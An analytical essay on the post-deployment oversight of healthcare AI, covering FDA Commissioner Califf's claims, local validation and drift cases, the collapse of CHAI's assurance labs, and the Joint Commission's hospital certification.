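In his *JAMA* interview, Califf discussed a widely used sepsis algorithm that had done worse in practice than in its first trials, according to ReachMD's *FDA Commissioner on the Challenges of Regulating AI in Healthcare* (2024). If he meant Epic's, the case is good evidence for local validation, because the developer's own figures badly misled hospitals about how the model would perform. But Michigan's researchers did validate the model, which he later said no health system could do. They could do it because sepsis in hospital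 appears in the hospital's own records within days. The study also doesn't demonstrate drift, since the model may have been this poor at Michigan from the beginning.

The University of Pennsylvania's health system came closer to the repeated testing Califf wants. It uses an algorithm that predicts which cancer patients may die soon and prompts their doctors to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes. KFF Health News reports that a routine check found the algorithm had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the study, said it had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. Penn met the first condition, but too late for those patients. It may also have come close to meeting the second, because states register deaths wherever they happen, which makes a death much easier to trace than a stroke.

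UC San Diego Health examined outcomes as well as accuracy. After it introduced a sepsis algorithm called COMPOSER, in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 17% in relative terms, according to slides by Longhurst, its chief clinical and innovation officer, in *Supporting Health AI for Impact*. A fall in deaths matters more to patients than an accuracy score, although other improvements in care could explain part of it. On follow-up, the evaluation falls within the exception Califf made at CHAI, because it covers only deaths before discharge. It also doesn't meet the first condition unless the hospital keeps repeating it.

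This work takes skilled people, but not an impossible number of them. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, told KFF Health News that auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours over eight to ten months. At that rate, auditing 50 models a year would need about one and a half full-time staff. A large academic system could afford that, but a small rural hospital with no data scientist probably could not. The delay is more worrying than the hours, because an algorithm could do harm for most of a year before its audit was finished.

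Hospitals cannot count on developers to monitor their tools after release. Only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA came with a plan for doing so, according to a review that Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. They describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, and propose statistical tests that need fewer cases with a confirmed outcome. Monitoring would then take less work, but the tests would not help the hospital in the stroke example unless the confirmed cases were a representative sample.

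The CHAI version of Califf's claim therefore still holds, with a few likely exceptions. Michigan, Penn and San Diego disprove the unqualified claim that no system can validate an algorithm in use, but none of them shows that a system can routinely trace strokes, cancers or other illnesses that other providers treat. Kaiser Permanente, which insures most of the patients it treats, can probably trace more of these illnesses than most systems can, because it should receive a bill when a member goes to an outside hospital. It still cannot trace them in members who have switched to another insurer.

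### Whether AI changes once it is in place

Califf sometimes explains the need for monitoring by saying that AI changes on its own. He told HealthExec that with generative AI in particular, "you put it in place and then it changes". He went further in an NPR interview, published as KBIA's *AI has been used in healthcare for decades now* (2024), saying that AI algorithms "are changing every day".

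This is wrong about most of the AI that the FDA has authorised. Those devices are generally locked, so when their performance drifts, it is usually because the data they receive have changed. Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, a large radiology practice, told HealthExec that some technical changes to scanners and imaging might affect accuracy more than differences in race and ethnicity among a hospital's patients.

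Califf is closer to the truth about generative AI, although a model normally changes because someone changes it, not because it is used on new patients. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) attributes changes in a clinical system to updates to its model, instructions or tools, and to new templates in the records it reads. A vendor's update can reach every customer at about the same time, whereas a new scanner affects one hospital. Generative software can also give inconsistent answers without any update. A team at Mass General Brigham in Boston tested a tool for finding research on genetic variants, and one member told KFF Health News that the tool gave different results when asked the same question several times in a short period.

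The cause determines how a hospital can detect the problem. If the vendor announces an update, the hospital can run a saved set of cases through the old and new versions and compare the answers that day, without waiting for patient outcomes. The saved cases gradually stop resembling current patients, so clinicians also need to review new ones. If the hospital uses a second AI model to grade the first, it also has to check whether the grader has changed.

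Checking the accuracy of some generative tools requires little long-term follow-up. Richwine and colleagues reported that the most common use of these tools in 2025, in 73% of hospitals, was writing notes from conversations between clinicians and patients. A doctor can correct such a note the same day. An algorithm that predicts a stroke within a year is much harder to check, because the patient may be in another hospital's care by then.

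## The proposal to share oversight

Neither the FDA nor the hospitals could do all the checking, so Califf wanted developers and outside assessors to share the work. The division is reasonable in principle, but it gives the largest job to hospitals, which have no general duty to do it and which he suspected of putting revenue first. The best-known part of the plan, a national network of testing laboratories, collapsed in 2025. A voluntary certificate for hospitals has since taken over part of its role.

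### Who would do what

Califf set out the plan in pieces between January 2024 and March 2025. At HLTH he repeated what he had told Congress, that the FDA is "sort of the referee" and industry the first line of defence. He said people wrongly imagine the agency is always present. According to MedCity News, he also wanted health systems, developers and data companies to look after each algorithm together throughout its life. At the Consumer Electronics Show he had called for "a community of entities" to certify that algorithms do good and not harm, PharmaVoice reported.

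| Party | Job in Califf's plan | Main pressure to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Write the rules | Voters and lobbying |
| FDA | Oversee standards and act as referee | The law and congressional scrutiny |
| Developers | Build sound algorithms and maintain them | FDA review, recalls and lawsuits |
| Health systems | Test algorithms on their own patients and follow those patients | Lawsuits and reputation |
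| Outside assessors | Certify that algorithms do good and not harm | Demand from customers |

After leaving office, Califf gave his clearest account of how the FDA and hospitals should divide responsibility. In March 2025 he told Ruth Reader of Politico that the FDA should oversee the standards for AI and that "mostly health systems" should put them into practice. He said health systems would first have to build ways of following up their patients. So he still wanted a central role for the agency, but he did not explain whether it would write the standards or approve other people's, or what it could do to a hospital that ignored them.

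### The comparison with farms

Califf's favourite precedent was the Food Safety Modernization Act. He told HealthExec that farmers have to follow FDA rules between inspections that may come only every five years. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper from the Paragon Health Institute, a market-oriented think tank, quotes a fuller version of the comparison, in which a vegetable farmer has to take it into account if cows upstream are contaminating the water. Califf wanted health systems and professional societies to regulate themselves in a similar way.

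One important similarity between farms and hospitals is that the danger depends on local conditions, which the farmer or the hospital staff can see and a distant inspector can't. For example, a farmer knows about the cows, and radiology staff know their department has bought a new scanner.

The comparison with food safety fits less well when something goes wrong. A farmer can have a water sample tested by a laboratory within days, but a hospital may wait a year to learn whether an algorithm predicted strokes correctly. Contaminated lettuce can make many people ill with the same strain of bacteria, which investigators can trace to its source, whereas a few extra missed diagnoses have nothing comparable to connect them.

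The two cases also differ legally. FDA rules bind the farmer even if inspections are rare, whereas the agency has no general power over how a hospital uses an algorithm. The farm example is therefore a better argument for giving hospitals a legal duty to check the algorithms they use than for letting them regulate themselves.

### Whether hospitals want to check

Califf openly acknowledged the main weakness of his plan, which was health systems' financial motives. In his CHAI speech, he said he was hearing that health systems judged whether AI was "effective" by whether it improved the finances of the department buying it. The FDA considers a product effective if it improves health. At HLTH, he said he was "very worried" that health systems were using AI mostly to separate profitable patients from unprofitable ones. He told Politico that clinicians and patients had become "financial objects".

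He gave no figures, and his suggestion that this was the biggest use of AI in American health care is doubtful. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals most often used generative AI to write clinical notes. Their finding doesn't cover predictive algorithms, though, and a hospital that sorted patients by profit might not say so in a survey.

Even if the practice is uncommon, it shows a limit of local validation. A hospital might use an algorithm to choose which heart patients to call with an offer of a follow-up appointment, when the developer trained it to predict which patients will bring in the most money. The hospital could test it every month and find that it predicts revenue very well, while sicker patients with poor insurance get no call. More testing would not reveal a fault, because the algorithm is doing what the hospital bought it to do, so someone other than the hospital has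 to decide what counts as success.

For algorithms that diagnose or predict disease, hospitals' motives are more mixed. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) points out that health systems have legal as well as ethical obligations to manage risks to patients. Paragon Health Institute expects fear of lawsuits to lead both hospitals and manufacturers to monitor algorithms voluntarily. That fear probably encourages them to watch for obvious failures, but it is much weaker when an algorithm slowly becomes less accurate, because a patient whose stroke it failed to predict may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

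Califf proposed changing what hospitals are paid for. In the CHAI speech, he imagined a connected data system that would continually compare medical decisions with their results, so that payers could reward the practices that worked best. This would address hospitals' financial motive, but the FDA doesn't set their payments. The plan also relies on patient follow-up that hospitals lack and would have little financial reason to build until the payments changed.

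Longhurst, of UC San Diego Health, has proposed that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, require hospitals to test and monitor AI locally. The proposal would also give the FDA more authority over outcomes data and postmarket surveillance. Few hospitals can manage without Medicare's money, so most would have to comply with the CMS requirement. This would create the legal duty that Califf's plan lacks, although small hospitals would still need help to meet it.

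### What an assurance lab would test

The "community of entities" soon became a specific proposal for assurance labs. CHAI's leaders set it out in a *JAMA* article published online at the end of 2023 and in print in January 2024. Its authors included Troy Tazbaz, the FDA's director of digital health, Micky Tripathi, then the government's coordinator for health IT, and researchers from Stanford, Johns Hopkins and the Mayo Clinic. They wanted a few pilot labs to work out the methods, according to Word & Brown's February 2024 news article, *Artificial Intelligence Is Making Critical Health Care Decisions. The Sheriff Is MIA*. In March 2024, Califf told CHAI that the FDA was considering a network of labs, an audit framework and a flexible form of certification.

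According to Paragon Health Institute, a lab would collect representative patient data from several health systems, run a developer's algorithm on the data, and report how well the algorithm did against criteria fixed in advance. A hospital could read the report before deciding whether to buy the algorithm. CHAI would certify the labs rather than run one, much as a standards body does. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, spoke of about 30 labs covering different regions and populations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

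A project that CHAI announced in May 2025 shows what shared oversight might have looked like. Two medical schools, Icahn at Mount Sinai and Morehouse, gave a company called BeeKeeperAI patient data with identifying details removed. The company runs heart failure algorithms from different vendors on the data in a secure computing environment.

Testing rival products on the same patients would give a hospital a comparison that FDA clearance does not, but it would not replace repeated local validation. Califf told HealthExec that "the big deal in AI isn't the pre-market phase". The JAMA proposal included some monitoring by labs, but most of the planning went into testing before purchase, which was the lesser part of the problem Califf described.

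### Objections to the labs

Mark Sendak, a data scientist at Duke, told the Senate Finance Committee in February 2024 that every health care organisation needs to be able to govern AI locally. An algorithm that does well at a university hospital may do badly at a small rural one. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, which summarises work by the law professor Nicholson Price, describes an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays. It worked at the hospital that developed it but failed at others because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease.

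Tripathi and Tazbaz accepted that the labs would have to allow for such differences. A lab could include rural patients and report their results separately, but Sendak is right that it could not reproduce every hospital's equipment and routines. The local checks he prefers would be difficult for many small hospitals, which Price notes lack the staff and infrastructure. Paragon Health Institute adds that if every hospital validated every product, the combined cost could greatly exceed the cost of developing it. A sensible compromise would be for a lab to reject poor products on behalf of all hospitals, then help small hospitals run a short test on their own patients.

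Conflicts of interest were harder to deal with. The obvious hosts for labs were university medical centres, many of which build their own AI or work with technology companies. Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), said nobody should feel compelled to submit their work to competitors for analysis, according to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*. Anderson replied that about 700 of CHAI's 3,000 members were startups and that no company had more than one seat in a working group. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as founding partners, had guaranteed seats on a board that advised CHAI's directors.

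Anderson's reply is about who runs CHAI, but the conflict would arise inside the labs. A rule against labs testing products that compete with their own would have been more convincing. CHAI's finances raised a similar problem. CHAI endorses companies, and one startup told Fierce Healthcare that some companies shared revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee.

John Ayers, who also thinks the FDA underuses its existing powers, wants the agency to validate AI itself. That would avoid the conflicts of interest, but it would leave the FDA with far more local checks than it could carry out. His other demand, which is easier to meet, is that makers at least have to show that their products improve patient outcomes, whoever oversees them. This rule would not catch drift, but it would help with Califf's worry about money, because a developer could no longer satisfy the regulator with an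 algorithm that was accurate but did not help patients. The rule would be hard to apply to measurement software, whose effect on outcomes may be too indirect for any affordable trial to detect.

Market-minded critics worry more about cost and about large companies using safety rules to keep out small ones. Paragon Health Institute doubts that hospitals can afford testing, and says that charging developers is untried outside FDA-regulated products. But it agrees with Califf that the FDA can't oversee AI alone. Its plan would add monitoring only for devices that could do serious harm and that may give different answers to the same input. For adaptive algorithms, the manufacturer and hospital would rerun the original premarket tests, less and less often if the results stayed stable. For generative AI, hospitals would pool summaries of errors and safety events in a registry.

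This would be cheaper than a network of labs, but it misses much of the problem because most authorised devices are locked. A locked bleeding detector, for example, would probably not qualify for extra monitoring, even after a new scanner had made it less accurate.

Brian Miller, a hospital doctor at Johns Hopkins and former FDA official, leads research on market-driven regulation. According to KFF's *FDA Regulation and the Dynamic Nature of AI* (2026), he is interested in what happens when the FDA applies a device framework from 1976 to technology that learns and changes. If that framework is the real obstacle, Congress would have to fix it, and private labs would only work around it.

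### How the labs collapsed

Official enthusiasm peaked in September 2024, when HHS deputy secretary Andrea Palm announced that the Biden administration would launch a national network. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare at the time that he did not know what the announcement meant. In October, about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met in Las Vegas. They were still asking who the labs' customers would be, who would pay and how poorer hospitals would see the results. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year.

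Anderson now calls the labs a misstep. He says the idea collapsed early in 2025 after conversations with health systems. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. That is far more than Stanford's 115 hours for auditing two models would suggest, although oversight involves much besides audits. Doctors and nurses wanted help monitoring the tools they already had.

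CHAI turned instead to companies that sell software for managing AI, calling them "assurance resource providers". Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* reports that CHAI certified two assurance labs, but these were presumably BeeKeeperAI and Citadel AI, which Gizmodo lists as assurance resource providers. In February 2026 CHAI told the companies to stop describing themselves as certified. Their software may well help hospitals detect drift, but a hospital that uses it is still checking its own AI, so this is not the independent certification Califf had in mind.

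The Trump administration first opposed CHAI publicly in October 2025, too late to have caused the collapse. O'Neill and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, then wrote in *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, published in the Washington Examiner, that the Biden administration had given CHAI and its corporate backers power to regulate startups. They promised not to make taxpayers fund assurance labs or any other regulatory model that HHS could not hold accountable. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, called CHAI a "cartel". Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition, though Anderson says no health care provider did.

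The first charge was wrong, because CHAI never had regulatory power. The point about accountability was better. Tazbaz and Tripathi had sat on CHAI's board as non-voting members until July 2024, while their department was promoting CHAI's idea. Fox reported in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* that four Republican members of Congress had already asked HHS to "walk back support" for the labs. The government still wants outside help and has hired ECRI, also a private nonprofit, on terms that the FDA can presumably enforce.

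Other organisations are trying parts of the original idea. The American Heart Association is working with Dandelion Health, a data company, on a lab for predictive AI in heart disease. Several states are setting up "sandboxes" where companies can test health AI. Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that Anderson still thinks the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work.

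### Certifying hospitals instead of algorithms

CHAI has had more success with the Joint Commission, the main organisation that accredits American hospitals. They announced a partnership in June 2025 and published joint guidance that September. CHAI published detailed governance playbooks in May 2026. The Joint Commission used them to create its Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification, which it launched in June. CHAI (2025) said the scheme would be open to more than 22,000 organisations.

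The certificate is voluntary, and its fee depends on an organisation's type and size. It covers five areas, according to Healthcare Dive: governance, reduction of risk and bias, data management, monitoring and validation of safety and effectiveness, and staff training. The Joint Commission checks whether a hospital has sound arrangements for using AI. It does not certify individual products, as the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) points out.

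Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey system with 18 hospitals, announced in July 2026 that it was the first to qualify. In August Anderson said that many of CHAI's members were preparing to follow, which suggests that Hackensack Meridian was then the only holder. The process took three weeks, but Hackensack Meridian had already been using its own AI framework for four years. Reviewers followed individual tools through the organisation, as they follow patients' care in an ordinary hospital survey, according to Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026).

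Three weeks is enough to find out whether a hospital monitors its algorithms, but not whether the algorithms are helping patients. In that respect, the certificate is more like the farm inspections Califf admired than the certification he asked for. Its other weakness is that well-prepared hospitals will apply first. Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, reports that the Joint Commission's leaders say they designed it for small rural clinics as well as major systems. Small clinics may still see little reason to pay for it unless CMS or an insurer requires it.

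In December 2026, the American College of Radiology announced a newer scheme, an accreditation programme for how radiology facilities govern, install and monitor AI. It applies more directly to the products on the FDA's list, most of which are for imaging. Jeffries (2026) reports in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* that the programme will start with ten pilot sites in 2027. Califf had wanted professional societies to do this kind of work.

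### The doctors' position

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants the FDA to oversee generative AI in medicine according to risk, with the closest attention to the products most able to hurt patients. It also wants doctors to stay in charge. In June 2026 its delegates adopted policies under which AI should assist decisions about care and insurance coverage but not make them. The policies also call for transparency and audits, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026).

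The call for audits fits Califf's plan well. Relying on doctors to catch mistakes is riskier. Price argues that clinicians often fail to recognise a flawed model, even with tools meant to explain its output, and that rushed staff tend to trust a computer's recommendations. A doctor who sees one patient at a time is also unlikely to notice drift. Price would have developers test how their products perform when clinicians supervise them very little, and have experts audit random samples once the products are in use.
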